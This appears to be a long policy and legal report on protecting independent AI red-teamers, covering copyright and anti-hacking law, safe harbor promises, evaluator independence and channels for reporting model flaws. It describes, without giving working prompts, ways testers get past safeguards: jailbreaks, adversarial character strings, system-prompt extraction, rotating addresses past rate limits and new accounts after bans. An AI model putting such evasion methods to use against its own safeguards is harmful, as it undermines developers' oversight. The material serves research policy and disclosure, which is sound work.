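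A rate limit stops a user who sends too many requests in a short time. Researchers said that they got around these limits by rotating internet addresses or by "backoff", in which a script waits longer after each error message before retrying. The Register of Copyrights observed that backoff complies with the limit, and that OpenAI's documentation explains how to do it. She was more tentative about rotating addresses, for which there was little evidence, but cited a 2016 decision in which a court rejected a section 1201 claim over blocked internet providers because visitors could get in through other providers. More basically, a rate limit only requires users to slow down, not to provide a password or anything else.

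Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, add hidden instructions, and filter inputs and outputs. The Register thought that none of these safeguards controls access to a work in the statute's sense, because users do not have to supply any particular information to get in. An almost unlimited variety of prompts passes the filters normally. She also doubted that a jailbreak circumvents anything, since the system appears to process it like any other prompt. The closest case was adding a string of seemingly random characters to a request the model would otherwise refuse, but she thought that even this may not bypass the model's training any more than clever wording does.

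A developer could object that section 1201 covers even weak digital locks. In 2000 a federal court in New York rejected the argument that the weak encryption on DVDs fell outside the section because it was easy to break. This objection partly undercuts the Register's reasoning, since evidence that filters often miss harmful content shows that they are weak, which by itself may not matter. Her better point is that a DVD player needs a key to unscramble the film, while a chatbot's user needs no key to get an answer.

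The Register did not decide whether users of a hosted chatbot access any copyrighted work. Nobody had settled whether copyright protects AI models, and users may communicate only with an intermediary program, not the model itself. She thought the research was probably lawful under copyright law, and that if it involved any copying that copyright restricts, all four factors courts weigh in deciding fair use would favor the researchers.

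### Why the petition failed

The petition failed mainly on causation. Researchers said they feared account suspensions, opaque changes to models and lawsuits, but an exemption from section 1201 would have removed only one ground for a lawsuit, and the developer could still have closed their accounts. Longpre and colleagues had written that protection from lawsuits would not prevent suspensions, and the Register quoted them.

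The evidence that researchers had been harmed was also weak. In *Masterkey*, a study of jailbreaks on several chatbots, Gelei Deng and colleagues reported that Baidu suspended accounts on its chatbot Ernie after repeated attempts. They therefore left Ernie out of the main experiment and tested it only on a small scale. They did not claim that copyright law had limited their work, and they reported no incidents from testing chatbots from OpenAI, Microsoft and Google.

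The supporters also relied on Reid Southen's tests of Midjourney. The Register of Copyrights noted that he opened two more accounts after his bans and completed the project, and that there was no evidence that Midjourney had threatened him over copyright locks. The threat of "legal action" in Midjourney's terms was vague and did not name him. She was also unconvinced by the claim that such suspensions cost hundreds of dollars, because Longpre and colleagues gave no supporting evidence and did not compare the sum with an ordinary research budget.

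Perlmutter was also unconvinced by the *New York Times* case. She looked up OpenAI's court filing herself and found its "hacking" allegations vague and not clearly linked to section 1201.

The Register accepted that researchers can show that a law deters them without producing a lawsuit or a threatening letter. But nobody had named a project that a researcher had abandoned because of section 1201, even though the supporters included a company that works with thousands of hackers and a network of academics who test AI models.

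Two other points in the recommendation may matter in later disputes. The Register warned that an unnecessary exemption could imply that similar research without an exemption violates section 1201, when it probably does not. She also said she would have had "significant reservations" about an exemption for work on other people's servers, because researchers would be using computing power that the developer pays for.

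### The agency that disagreed

The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), the part of the Commerce Department that advises the Register on exemptions, wanted her to grant one. It still agreed with most of her legal analysis, including her views on new accounts and rate limits. It disagreed with her about the law only on one kind of jailbreak. NTIA thought a researcher would be circumventing a lock by using a jailbreak to extract a system prompt that the developer had trained the model not to reveal.

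NTIA's system-prompt example is better than a jailbreak that produces a poison recipe, because the prompt exists before the user asks for it, its author may own the copyright, and the developer has tried to keep users from reading it. The Register replied only that jailbreaking, as described in the evidence, was unlikely to involve circumvention, so a researcher who wants to publish a company's system prompt has less reassurance than one who only wants to show that the model will write malware.

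NTIA also gave more weight to academics who said that fear of section 1201 discouraged them, separately from any fear of losing their accounts. It added that a contract ban does not make the copyright question irrelevant, because breaking a user agreement may have milder consequences for a researcher than violating section 1201. This is a fair criticism of the Register's reasoning, since a person can be willing to lose an account but unwilling to risk a federal claim. It does not show whether anyone had actually dropped a project for that reason.

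As a fallback, NTIA asked the Register to read the existing exemption for security research more broadly, suggesting that biased or infringing output might count as a "security flaw or vulnerability". She declined, partly because nobody had petitioned to expand the exemption and partly because it covers only lawfully acquired devices or work done with the owner's authorization. It therefore would not have helped people testing a chatbot against the developer's wishes. The Justice Department's charging policy also uses the phrase "security flaw or vulnerability", and a broad reading there would help researchers more.

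The Librarian of Congress denied the exemption in October 2024, but some supporters were pleased with the reasons. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office* called the rationale "actually good news" because the Office had clarified that common AI research techniques alone do not violate section 1201. HackerOne's *A Partial Victory for AI Researchers* took a similar view in its title. Researchers can now cite a favorable official opinion, but a court could disagree with it. The Register also limited most of her conclusions to the evidence before her, which she repeatedly described as thin.

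### The next round of exemptions

The U.S. Copyright Office's *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle* announces a proposed rule of October 28, 2026, which sorts requests for new or expanded exemptions into ten classes. The overview names the subject of only one class, the repair of computer programs, and does not mention AI research. Supporters' comments are due on December 7, 2026, opponents' on February 22, 2027, and replies on March 22. Petitions were due by August 24, 2026, so if none of the ten classes covers AI research, supporters of an exemption for it will have to wait for another three-year round or persuade Congress to act.

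The existing exemption for security research will probably be renewed. Blaze and Bellovin requested this in *Petition to Renew a Current Exemption Under 17 U.S.C. § 1201*, and the Copyright Office intends to recommend renewing every exemption except the one for repairing medical devices, which drew substantial opposition. Renewed exemptions would run from October 2027 to October 2030. The security research exemption will help people who examine an AI program on their own devices more than people who test a chatbot on its developer's servers.

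### Material that is illegal to hold

One of the Hacking Policy Council's examples in 2024 was a test of whether someone could manipulate an AI system into producing synthetic child abuse material. The exemption would not have made that test legal, even if the Register had recommended granting it.

The main US federal offenses involving child sexual abuse material apply to people who knowingly receive, possess or distribute it. A user who gets such an image from an innocent request may therefore have a defense. A researcher who deliberately asks for one knows what she is trying to obtain, and federal law has no general exception for research. People who work on AI safety often say that the law imposes strict liability, meaning that a good motive is no excuse, but the term refers to offenses for which prosecutors do not have to prove what the accused knew or intended.

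The federal definition of child pornography includes computer-generated images that are indistinguishable from photographs of real children in sexual situations, as well as pictures altered to show an identifiable child. A separate statute covers obscene drawings and other invented images. The Constitution limits these bans somewhat. The Supreme Court struck down a broader ban on virtual images in 2002. In February 2025, a federal judge in Wisconsin dismissed a charge of possessing obscene AI-generated images at home but let charges of producing and distributing them proceed. The government appealed the dismissal. A researcher who stores test results on a university computer, or sends them to a developer, would be unwise to rely on that ruling.

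When a model generates child sexual abuse material, saving the image may be a crime and emailing it to the developer may be another, even though people reporting flaws are usually advised to save the output and attach it as proof. Federal law provides a narrow defense to a possession charge for someone who had fewer than three images and promptly destroyed them or reported them to law enforcement, without letting anyone else see them. The defense does not cover sending an image to the company whose model made it. A developer that learns of the material may also have to report it to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, the US clearinghouse for such reports, and that report could draw the researcher into an investigation.

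Researchers have found ways to study the problem without looking at the images. In 2023 David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory searched LAION-5B, a huge collection of links to images for training AI models, by comparing digital fingerprints of its images with those of known abuse material. Child-protection organizations with the legal authority to handle such images helped verify the matches. Fingerprints of known images cannot show whether a generator will produce new ones. To test for that, a researcher has to rely on indirect signs, such as whether the generator makes sexual images of adults, or leave the test to someone with legal permission.

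In November 2025, the British government proposed such a permission, which would let authorized AI developers and child-protection organizations check whether models can produce this material. Independent researchers without authorization would not benefit directly, but they could pass their suspicions to an authorized group.

### Five tests under US law

The table applies these laws to five tests that a researcher might run on a hosted model without the developer's permission. "Settled" means a statute or a binding court decision answers the question. The other entries give agency opinions, decisions that bind only some courts, or the more likely reading of an open question.

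| Test | Contract | Anti-hacking law (CFAA) | Copyright locks (section 1201) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sending a jailbreak prompt from a valid account | Breach of OpenAI's and Anthropic's rules | Open; *Van Buren* favors the researcher | Probably no violation, in the Register's opinion; NTIA disagrees if the prompt extracts the system prompt |
| Opening a new account after a ban | Breach if the terms exclude banned users | Serious risk; *Power Ventures* found a violation after permission was expressly withdrawn | No violation, in the opinion of the Register, NTIA and most district courts to consider valid credentials |
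| Sending automated queries past a rate limit | Breach if the terms ban scripts or evading limits | Open; deliberately disrupting the service is a separate offense (settled) | Probably no violation, in the opinion of the Register and NTIA |
| Deliberately reaching another user's private data | Breach | Violation if the data is technically off limits to the researcher (settled) | Depends on the method; breaking a login system could be a violation |
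| Generating sexual images of children | Breach | Open, as for other prompts | Probably no violation, as for other jailbreaks |

As the last row shows, a researcher with good defenses under both hacking and copyright law could still be prosecuted for the image itself.

The Copyright Office sees little difference between a banned user's new account and anyone else's, because both supply a valid password. Under the CFAA, however, the ban may be what makes the access unlawful. A researcher who read only the Copyright Office's view could easily conclude, wrongly, that opening a new account after a ban carries no legal risk.

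### Britain and the European Union

Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990 makes it an offense to use a computer to access programs or data knowing that the access is unauthorized. British courts considered a question similar to the one in *Van Buren* long before the US Supreme Court did. In 1997 a court held that two police officers who obtained vehicle records for private purposes had not committed the basic offense, because they were entitled to access the police computer. Two years later the House of Lords, then the highest court, criticized part of that reasoning and held that permission to see some data on a system does not extend to other data of the same kind. A tester who accesses another customer's conversation would have difficulty defending that access under the 1999 decision. The decision is less useful for judging a jailbreak that only makes a model write something new.

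In December 2025, the act had no defense for good-faith research, but the security minister, Dan Jarvis, said the government was looking at creating one for researchers who find and share vulnerabilities within certain safeguards. If Parliament limited the defense to security vulnerabilities, a person testing for discrimination would face the same uncertainty as under the US charging policy.

British law can also apply to the text a chatbot produces. The Terrorism Act 2000 makes it an offense to collect or record information likely to be useful to a terrorist, and a jailbreak that gets a chatbot to give bomb instructions may produce such information. A reasonable excuse is a defense, and Parliament has specified that academic research can be one. An amateur who finds the same jailbreak would have to persuade a court that her excuse was reasonable.

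The European Union leaves computer crimes to national law, within limits set by a 2013 directive on attacks against information systems. The directive requires member states to punish intentional access to a system without right if the offender gets past a security measure and the case is not minor. Its preamble says that a breach of a user policy or terms of service should not be the sole basis for criminal proceedings. This position favors researchers on a question that the US Supreme Court left open in a footnote, but a preamble only guides how a directive is interpreted and does not itself create a defense.

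Portugal went further in December 2025, when it changed its cybercrime law to exempt certain security research from punishment. The researcher must aim only to find vulnerabilities that she did not create and to improve security by disclosing them. She may not seek payment beyond her normal professional earnings, disrupt the service, steal passwords or alter data. She must promptly report what she finds to the system's owner and the national cybersecurity authority. She must also keep any data she obtains confidential and delete it within ten days after the vulnerability is fixed.

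These conditions suit a bug in a website better than a flaw in a model. It is often unclear when a jailbreak has been fixed, so it is also unclear when the ten days begin. The law also does not mention biased output. Because the best-known chatbots run on American companies' systems, a researcher in Lisbon who meets every condition could still face a lawsuit in California.

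## Safe harbor promises to researchers

A company can remove much of the legal risk of testing its products by promising in writing not to punish people who follow stated rules. Software companies have long made such promises. GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code, promises not to sue participants in its bug bounty program or report them to the police for accidental or good-faith violations of the program's policy. It also treats their research as authorized under the CFAA and the DMCA, the federal laws on hacking and on digital locks.

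In March 2024, Longpre and colleagues asked AI developers to make similar promises to people who test how a model behaves. They asked for a legal safe harbor, which is protection from lawsuits. They also asked for a technical safe harbor, which is protection from account suspension, because a company that has promised not to sue can still close an account.

### The 2024 proposal

The paper gives wording that a company could adopt. The company promises not to threaten or bring legal action against anyone who does good-faith research and complies with its vulnerability disclosure policy. It then makes four more specific legal promises:

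- It will not claim under the DMCA that the researcher circumvented its technical protections. The Copyright Office later concluded that most jailbreaks probably don't violate that law anyway, so this clause mainly adds certainty.
- It considers the research "authorized" under the CFAA and similar state laws. This could help against prosecutors as well as the company, because the main hacking offenses depend on a lack of permission.
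- It waives any part of its terms of use and usage policies that would forbid the research, but only for that research. A tester who also used her account to send spam would still be in breach.
- If someone else takes legal action against the researcher, the company will take steps to make it known that she acted in good faith. A publisher might sue her, for example, after she got a model to reproduce its articles.

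The paper's abstract refers to "indemnifying" safety research, which normally means covering someone's losses. The proposed wording does not promise that, so a researcher sued by a publisher would get a helpful statement from the developer but would still have to pay her own lawyer.

Under the technical safe harbor, a company promises to make "all reasonable efforts" not to penalize accounts used for good-faith research. It must not restrict research on the grounds that the results might hurt its interests. It must run an access program in which independent reviewers consider research proposals promptly and openly. If it restricts an account for alleged misuse, it must offer a transparent appeal, and it must reinstate researchers it wrongly penalized. The wording doesn't require a refund for the time they were locked out.

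The researcher has duties too. She may test only the systems the company lists as in scope, and she must report vulnerabilities promptly. She must not invade anyone's privacy, disrupt the service, destroy data or make the product worse for other users. If she comes across another person's data, she must stop, report it immediately and delete her copies. She must also keep the details of a vulnerability confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days, and for longer if publishing them would be illegal.

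Most of these duties come from security programs, but Longpre and colleagues apply them to a wider range of research. They extend the Justice Department's definition of good-faith security research to cover research into any unwanted behavior that the usage policy normally forbids users to elicit. Testing whether a model produces hate speech would qualify. However, the company still decides which systems are in scope. If it lists its website but not its models, someone who jailbreaks a model gets no protection.

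### Who decides what counts as good faith

Some developers already had safe harbors in early 2024, but Meta's and Anthropic's gave the company "final and sole discretion for whether you are acting in good faith". If a researcher privately reported that a chatbot encourages self-harm, waited 90 days and then published her findings, the company could decide that she had acted in bad faith to get publicity, and withdraw its protection without anyone else's agreement.

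She might have a legal argument, since American courts sometimes require a company to use this kind of discretion honestly. But she would have to make it in a lawsuit, which the safe harbor was supposed to spare her. A university lawyer who read the clause in advance could not confidently tell her that she was protected. Longpre and colleagues consider removing sole discretion the most important condition of a legal safe harbor.

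Companies understandably want the clause because some people who report flaws are trying to extort money, and a company doesn't want its own promise quoted against it when it sues them. But it could still sue an extortionist without the clause. It would only have to convince a judge that the person acted in bad faith, which should not be difficult if they demanded money for their silence.

OpenAI widened its safe harbor in late January 2024, after reading an early draft of the paper, by adding "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research". Longpre and colleagues judged the new policy the closest to a full legal safe harbor of those at the seven companies they compared, but found its scope ambiguous. The word "academic", for instance, might exclude a journalist or an artist. They had emailed OpenAI to ask about research exemptions from its usage policy and received no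 reply.

| Company | Protection for researchers in March 2024 |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | Security research, model vulnerability research and academic research on model safety |
| Anthropic | Security research only, at the company's sole discretion |
| Meta | Privacy and security problems in Llama 2, such as extracting its training data, at the company's sole discretion |
| Cohere | No safe harbor, but the usage policy allowed adversarial attacks if testers reported forbidden output |
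| Google, Inflection, Midjourney | None |

The entry for Google is doubtful because the paper's comparison lists no safe harbor for the company, while its main text includes Google among companies that have bug bounties "and even safe harbors".

Only OpenAI's safe harbor clearly covered more than traditional security, but developers have since rewritten many of their policies. The OpenAI and Anthropic usage policies that took effect in November 2026 contain no general exemption for safety testing. Researchers who want either company's protection therefore need a separate promise, usually in a disclosure policy or the rules of a bounty program. They should check that it covers the model's answers as well as the company's servers, and that it names their kind of research.

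### HackerOne's standard text

Companies can adopt a standard safe harbor instead of writing their own. In January 2026 HackerOne introduced one for its customers, the Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor. A company that adopts it promises to treat good-faith AI research as authorized, refrain from legal action, grant limited exemptions from restrictive terms of service, and support researchers if third parties pursue claims over authorized work. These promises closely match the legal half of the 2024 proposal.

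HackerOne introduced a safe harbor for ordinary security research in 2022. Its later AI version covers tests of a model's behavior, including ways around its safeguards, even when the results aren't security flaws in the traditional sense. Under HackerOne's guidance, a company should not have sole discretion to decide whether a researcher acted in good faith. If the two disagree, they should try to reach agreement and otherwise look to common practice in security research. The company should not withdraw protection retroactively.

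This is better for researchers than the clauses Meta and Anthropic used in 2024, but HackerOne does not name a person or body to settle disputes when the two sides interpret common practice differently. AI research also has less common practice to consult. Longpre and colleagues found that researchers' views on acceptable testing varied widely, including on whether to warn a company before publishing.

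The safe harbor applies only to AI systems that the adopting company owns or controls, according to Help Net Security's *HackerOne extends Safe Harbor protections to AI testing*. For example, a bank that runs a customer-service chatbot on an OpenAI model can authorize tests of the chatbot, but it can't waive OpenAI's rules or promise that OpenAI won't act. A researcher who jailbreaks the chatbot may also be jailbreaking OpenAI's model, with permission only from the bank.

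Adopting the statement also does not change a program's scope. A company could display HackerOne's AI safe harbor badge while listing only its website as open to testing. Nor does the company promise to keep a researcher's account open. The exemption from the terms weakens the usual justification for a ban, but HackerOne's text does not commit a company to hear appeals or reinstate accounts.

HackerOne turns on its older safe harbor by default for new programs, but customers have to opt in to the AI one. After that, only HackerOne's staff can turn it off, which makes it harder for a company to drop the promise during a dispute. HackerOne names the UK Ministry of Defence, General Motors, John Deere and the US Postal Service as organizations that offer safe harbor, but it doesn't say whether they have adopted the AI version, and it names no AI developer that has. The framework therefore shows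 that workable wording exists, but it doesn't show that the makers of the leading models have accepted it.

HackerOne tells customers that researchers may prefer programs that display its badge, and that regulators may come to expect one. Both claims may be true, but HackerOne sells the programs in which companies adopt safe harbor statements, so it has a commercial interest in describing those statements as essential.

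### Would attackers claim protection?

Longpre and colleagues argue that criminals could not gain protection merely by calling themselves researchers, because a safe harbor protects conduct, not a type of person, and a court can judge the conduct afterwards. They take this argument from a 2022 proposal by Abdo and others for a safe harbor for research on social media platforms.

A safe harbor promise protects only people who follow its rules, so a developer can still sue someone who misuses a flaw and calls himself a researcher. If two people use the same jailbreak to get a chatbot to write malicious software, the promise covers the one who reports it to the developer the next day and keeps the details confidential, but not the one who sells the software.

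This is a good answer for lawsuits, because they come after the event, when there is evidence of what the person did with the result. Even so, Longpre and colleagues concede that their proposal needs to engage more fully with counterarguments and that its effects on misuse need more empirical study.

The answer works less well for account suspensions, because an automated filter has to act within seconds, before anyone can judge what the user did with the output. If the developer relaxed its filters for everyone who claimed to be a researcher, attackers would claim to be researchers too. Longpre and colleagues accept that an exemption from moderation may need a review in advance, or at least when a suspension seems unfair.

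Longpre and colleagues write that a company's safe harbor would protect researchers from civil but not criminal liability. That may be a little too pessimistic for hacking law. A company cannot forbid a prosecutor to bring charges, but if it authorized the access in writing, the prosecutor would struggle to prove that the access was unauthorized.

When a model's output is itself illegal, such as a sexual image of a child, the developer's permission does not make it lawful to possess. Even a sincere promise not to sue could mislead a researcher who took it as general clearance. Longpre and colleagues want governments to issue clear guidelines for this kind of testing and, where appropriate, to create their own safe harbors. A policy statement from prosecutors could provide some of this protection, as the Justice Department's 2022 policy did for security research, but they think a guarantee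 may require a statute.

### Approval in advance or appeal afterwards

A technical safe harbor requires someone to distinguish researchers from attackers. Longpre and colleagues suggest two ways to do this without leaving the decision entirely to the developer.

One proposal is for developers to let universities, government bodies or civil society organizations approve researchers. Each organization would get its own keys to the developer's programming interface, so the developer could trace queries back to that organization. The organization would choose its own researchers and be responsible for any misuse. Meta has used the University of Michigan as an intermediary for research on its social media data. The paper proposes starting with the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR), a US program that shares computing power and data with researchers.

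This approach would let a filter recognize approved researchers before it suspends them. It would also make it harder for a developer to favor friendly applicants, though Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that a developer could still pick only a few partners and leave out its critics. If the organizations are liable for misuse, a university that is responsible for every query has reason to refuse the riskiest projects, which may include the tests for weapons instructions that matter most to the public.

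Approval also takes time, and people sometimes find flaws by accident. A nurse who notices that a chatbot recommends a dangerous dose and tries variations of the question to see how often it happens probably won't have applied to a university for approval first.

An appeal after suspension would suit the researcher better, since she would need no approval to start. Under the 2024 proposal, the developer would publish its criteria and decisions and ideally use independent reviewers. But she would lose access while she waited, and the process would help little if reviewers rarely changed a decision, as has been the case with Anthropic's existing appeals.

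An appendix to the paper combines the approaches. Before testing, a researcher registers her name, API key, affiliation, timeline and the forbidden topics she intends to study. If a filter flags her account, the developer looks for her registration. It then checks whether she belongs to a recognized institution, whether the flagged prompts match her plan, and whether she has published flaws without the required notice. If the developer still has doubts, it may suspend her account and contact her supervisor. She can then appeal, ideally to an independent reviewer, with a fair time limit such as 30 days.

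This seems the most practical version, because the developer gets evidence of intent that predates the suspicious prompts. Its weakness is the test of affiliation. Reid Southen, the artist whom Midjourney repeatedly suspended, is listed on the paper without an institution, so he might not qualify for the protection he helped propose. The developer also learns from the registration what a critic is about to examine, and could quietly fix that one behavior before the tests begin while leaving similar ones alone.

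A reviewer could consider an independent researcher's past reports instead of an affiliation. This would help experienced amateurs, such as those already in bug bounty programs, but not someone making a first report.

### Pressure from evaluators

Organizations that test AI models can put some pressure on developers to offer safe harbors. Transluce, a non-profit testing laboratory, normally gives developers advance notice of serious security vulnerabilities under its *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, last updated in August 2026. But it may withhold that notice from a developer that has no reasonable disclosure policy offering safe harbor, or that has repeatedly retaliated against researchers or evaluators.

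Developers would rather fix a flaw before the public hears of it, so the prospect of losing advance notice gives them a reason to offer researchers protection. But if Transluce publishes a serious jailbreak without warning, it also exposes the developer's users, who had no say in the company's legal policies. Transluce says only that it "may" withhold notice, so it can still warn a hostile company when failing to do so would be too dangerous.

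The policy follows AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, a network of organizations that evaluate AI systems. AEF-1 sets minimum conditions for calling an evaluation independent. Under requirement 5.4, evaluators must publish and follow a responsible disclosure policy. This creates an orderly way to report flaws, but the requirement does not bind developers, so it cannot make them promise anything in return.

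The AI Evaluator Forum has also asked companies for promises, in an open letter with more than 100 signatories titled *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). The letter responded to developers who had called for outside evaluators to work inside their companies. It asks developers to protect these evaluators from retaliation over unflattering findings, including lawsuits, and to limit the scope of non-disclosure agreements. It also calls for funding arrangements that would keep evaluators in business after a critical report. Arvind Narayanan, who co-wrote the 2024 safe harbor paper, and Adam Gleave of FAR.AI both signed the letter.

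The letter says that embedded evaluators should complement broader access for independent researchers, not replace it. A company can welcome a few chosen evaluators while still banning unsolicited testing. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) describes a lopsided power dynamic between evaluators and the companies they assess, with no uniform rules. An evaluator who works inside a company needs its continued cooperation and so has reason to avoid offending it.

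Bak-Coleman (2026) argues in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* that AEF-1 does too little about this dependence. The standard includes a question about whether evaluation staff simultaneously work for the developer or its direct competitors, but none about whether they recently left or have a job offer. According to Bak-Coleman, a team that assessed Anthropic answered "No" while one of its evaluators was discussing a job there. By comparison, the journal *PNAS* treats competing interests from the previous 48 months as relevant.

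AEF-1 also bars the developer under evaluation from controlling the evaluator, but it does not expressly bar a rival from doing so. Bak-Coleman gives the example of Goodfire, which OpenAI announced as an embedded assessor in November 2026. Anthropic had invested in Goodfire in 2025. There is no public evidence that Anthropic controls Goodfire, and the standard would require Goodfire to disclose the stake if Anthropic still holds it. The example shows a gap in the rules but does not show that an evaluation was biased.

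Bak-Coleman adds that AEF-1 cannot prevent a developer from using the prospect of future access to influence a current evaluation. A safe harbor for outsiders would partly address that problem. Someone who tests a chatbot through an ordinary account doesn't need the company's invitation, and the company would have less leverage over her if it could not ban her for an embarrassing result.

### State bills and the European code

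Governments could require safe harbors instead of waiting for companies to offer them. NTIA's *AI System Access for Researchers and Other Third Parties* lists researchers' liability for copyright or contract claims as one of three principal risks of outside access. *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* (Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre, 2024) pointed out that Congress encourages companies to protect security research but had not done the same for AI safety research. *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research*, a Stanford HAI policy brief based on that paper, asks policymakers to make a safe harbor a top priority.

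In *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research*, Disclose.io (2026), a project that promotes standard safe harbor language, reviewed ten bills on advanced AI models in seven states. None of the bills creates an offense for researchers, but none contains a safe harbor for authorized security research that uses an advanced model. The four that had become law, in California, Connecticut, Illinois and New York, instead require large developers to assess catastrophic risks, publish safety plans and report incidents.

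This finding concerns people who use AI to test other systems. Suppose a hospital hires a tester to find weaknesses in its network, and she asks a chatbot to help interpret the results. A developer with a legal duty to reduce the risk of cyberattacks may prefer to refuse her, because it can't easily check that the hospital gave permission. The laws cover only disasters, such as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in damage. But Disclose.io expects developers to restrict any abilities that could contribute to a disaster, including ones that are useful in ordinary testing. It presents this as an inference and notes that AI companies refused such requests before legislators wrote the bills.

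Disclose.io prefers Connecticut's definition of a cyberattack, which involves access "without authorization", or beyond what the owner allowed, that corrupts data or a system or makes either unavailable. The hospital's tester has authorization, so her work is not a cyberattack, and the developer need not plan for it as a risk. A bill introduced in Michigan, by contrast, refers to any cyberattack "conducted by or assisted by a foundation model" and does not specify that the access must be unauthorized.

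The Connecticut definition is not a safe harbor, because it does not prohibit the developer from refusing the tester or closing her account. It also offers little to someone who jailbreaks the chatbot itself. She can't rely on the word "authorization" if the developer has not authorized her test. A typical jailbreak would probably fall outside the definition for another reason, because it makes a model produce a bad answer without damaging data or taking the service offline.

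The European Union has gone further in its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can sign to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Under the safety chapter, signatories agree to give independent external evaluators adequate free access to models that could pose the most serious risks, and not to retaliate against them, legally or technically, for testing the models or publishing what they find. In return, evaluators may not deliberately disrupt the service, misuse confidential user data, endanger public safety or use their findings as threats, and they must follow the company's published disclosure procedure.

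These terms resemble the 2024 proposal and, like it, combine legal and technical protection. They are narrower because they protect evaluators who receive access under the Code, and the developer selects those evaluators using criteria it publishes. Someone who finds a jailbreak through an ordinary account can't assume that the Code covers them.

It was also unclear for some time who would qualify to evaluate models under the Code. The European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026) shows that in June 2026 its AI Office was still asking experts what qualifications and independence to require, and planning a workshop for July. The office has since presented a report on the workshop, *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*. Strict requirements would help keep out evaluators with conflicts of interest but could also exclude small groups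 and individuals, who have the most to lose from a lawsuit or a closed account.

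## Finding where to send a report

A researcher who trusts a developer not to sue her or close her account still has to find the right people to tell. With ordinary software, she would usually write to the vendor's security team. AI developers often have two or three email addresses for different kinds of report, according to the FLARE-AI paper by Longpre and colleagues. Many of the AI researchers they spoke to did not know how to report a flaw to OpenAI or Anthropic, or could not tell which channel to use.

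### Security, safety or content

Suppose the researcher has used a universal jailbreak to get instructions for making a poison from a chatbot. The jailbreak looks like a security problem because an attacker could exploit it. But the chatbot only wrote an answer it should have withheld, so a company may treat the flaw as a safety or content problem and leave it to a different team.

Organizations differ on which flaws they treat as security vulnerabilities. Transluce includes universal jailbreaks but classes most other faults in a model's behavior separately, as "behavioral flaws". Google and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI, maker of the chatbot Grok) exclude jailbreaks from their security programs. OpenAI has one form for content that breaks its rules and another, hosted by the bug bounty company Bugcrowd, for security flaws. Some flaws could go on either form.

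For jailbreaks, Google relies on the feedback tools in its products. Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried two of them. The first is a thumbs-down button, which lets users label a response "Offensive/Unsafe" or "Took a harmful action". Google does not acknowledge this feedback, and users cannot find out whether anyone acted on it. The second is a form for legal complaints, where users explain why the content was unlawful in their country. Google warns on the form that it may take no action.

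These tools suit someone who gets a bad answer by accident, but not someone with a jailbreak, because they have no place to describe the method. If Google blocks the poison recipe but not the method, an attacker can use the same method to ask about explosives. Google's staff may be able to work out the method from the conversation that led to the response, but only if someone reads it, and the reporter can't show that her click is more urgent than anyone else's.

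### The unanswered report to SpaceXAI

In the rules of its bounty program, SpaceXAI tells people to send "model issues" to a safety mailbox. Rich Barton-Cooper used it in October 2025 to report a universal jailbreak. He included screenshots of several harmful responses, including redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on building a highly destructive chemical weapon. He says he received only an automated reply. He and Gleave published their article about ten months after the report.

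This is one reporter's account of one email, and the article includes no comment from SpaceXAI. The company may have read the report and fixed the jailbreak without telling him, or nobody may have opened it. He could find out only by asking the model for chemical weapon instructions again. Without an answer, he also doesn't know whether anyone is working on a fix, so he has no good way to choose a publication date.

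Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest that fear of lawsuits may give companies a reason to leave reports unanswered. They cite legal scholars who warned in 2024 that a developer's written record of its model's risks could later help people sue it for negligence. They add that OpenAI testified in April 2026 in support of a bill to limit liability for mass harm from advanced AI, although it later retreated from that position. The testimony suggests that developers worry about liability, but it is not evidence that any of them ignored a report for that reason. Ignoring a report would also be legally risky, because the company and the sender would both still have the email, and a court might judge the company harshly for not acting on a warning.

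To draw attention to their findings, both men have had to approach people they knew on the relevant teams, which they have found works better than using public addresses. Gleave's organization, FAR.AI, has more of these contacts than most because it tests models for several developers before release. A student who finds a jailbreak on her own probably has none. Gleave reports that companies still dispute how severe FAR.AI's findings are, set their own timetables for repairs and don't guarantee that they will act.

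### Twelve reporting systems compared

Longpre and colleagues compared 12 of the most prominent systems for reporting AI flaws and incidents, checking the forms between July 2025 and January 2026. Four of the systems belong to developers and cover only the developer's own products. The other eight cover any company's AI:

- CERT/CC's form leads to its usual process for coordinating disclosure.
- The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the US government, takes reports of security incidents.
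- MITRE ATLAS collects attacks on AI systems.
- 0DIN, which belongs to Mozilla, is a bug bounty platform for AI.
- The AI Vulnerability Database (AVID), the AI Incident Database (AIID) and AIAAIC keep public records of AI failures.
- The OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, has written a common framework for incident reports.

The ranges in the table arise because some questions appear only after certain answers.

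| System | Anonymous reports | Route to publication | Process for sharing reports | Required fields | Total fields |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (HackerOne) | Yes | Yes | Yes | 5 | 9–20 |
| Google (AI bug bounty) | No | Yes | Yes | 8–9 | 10–12 |
| OpenAI (content form) | No | No | No | 6–9 | 12–15 |
| OpenAI (Bugcrowd) | No | Yes | Yes | 4 | 7 |
| CERT/CC | Yes | Yes | Yes | 13 | 23–29 |
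| CISA | No | No | Yes | 18–20 | 28–45 |
| MITRE ATLAS | No | No | Yes | 15 | 53 |
| AVID | No | Yes | No | 6 | 13–19 |
| 0DIN | No | Yes | Yes | 9 | 10 |
| AIID | Yes | Yes | No | 7 | 19 |
| AIAAIC | No | Yes | No | 9 | 10 |
| OECD | No | Yes | Yes | 7 | 29 |

Only three of the 12 allow anonymous reports, which matters to people who could lose their accounts for testing a model. Even anonymity may not fully protect a reporter, because a developer that receives her exact prompts could search its logs for the account that sent them.

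Nine systems have a route to publication, and eight have a process for sharing reports with other organizations. These figures describe policies, which can differ from practice. The eight include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI's Bugcrowd program, but the same paper finds little evidence that AI developers share reports with competitors.

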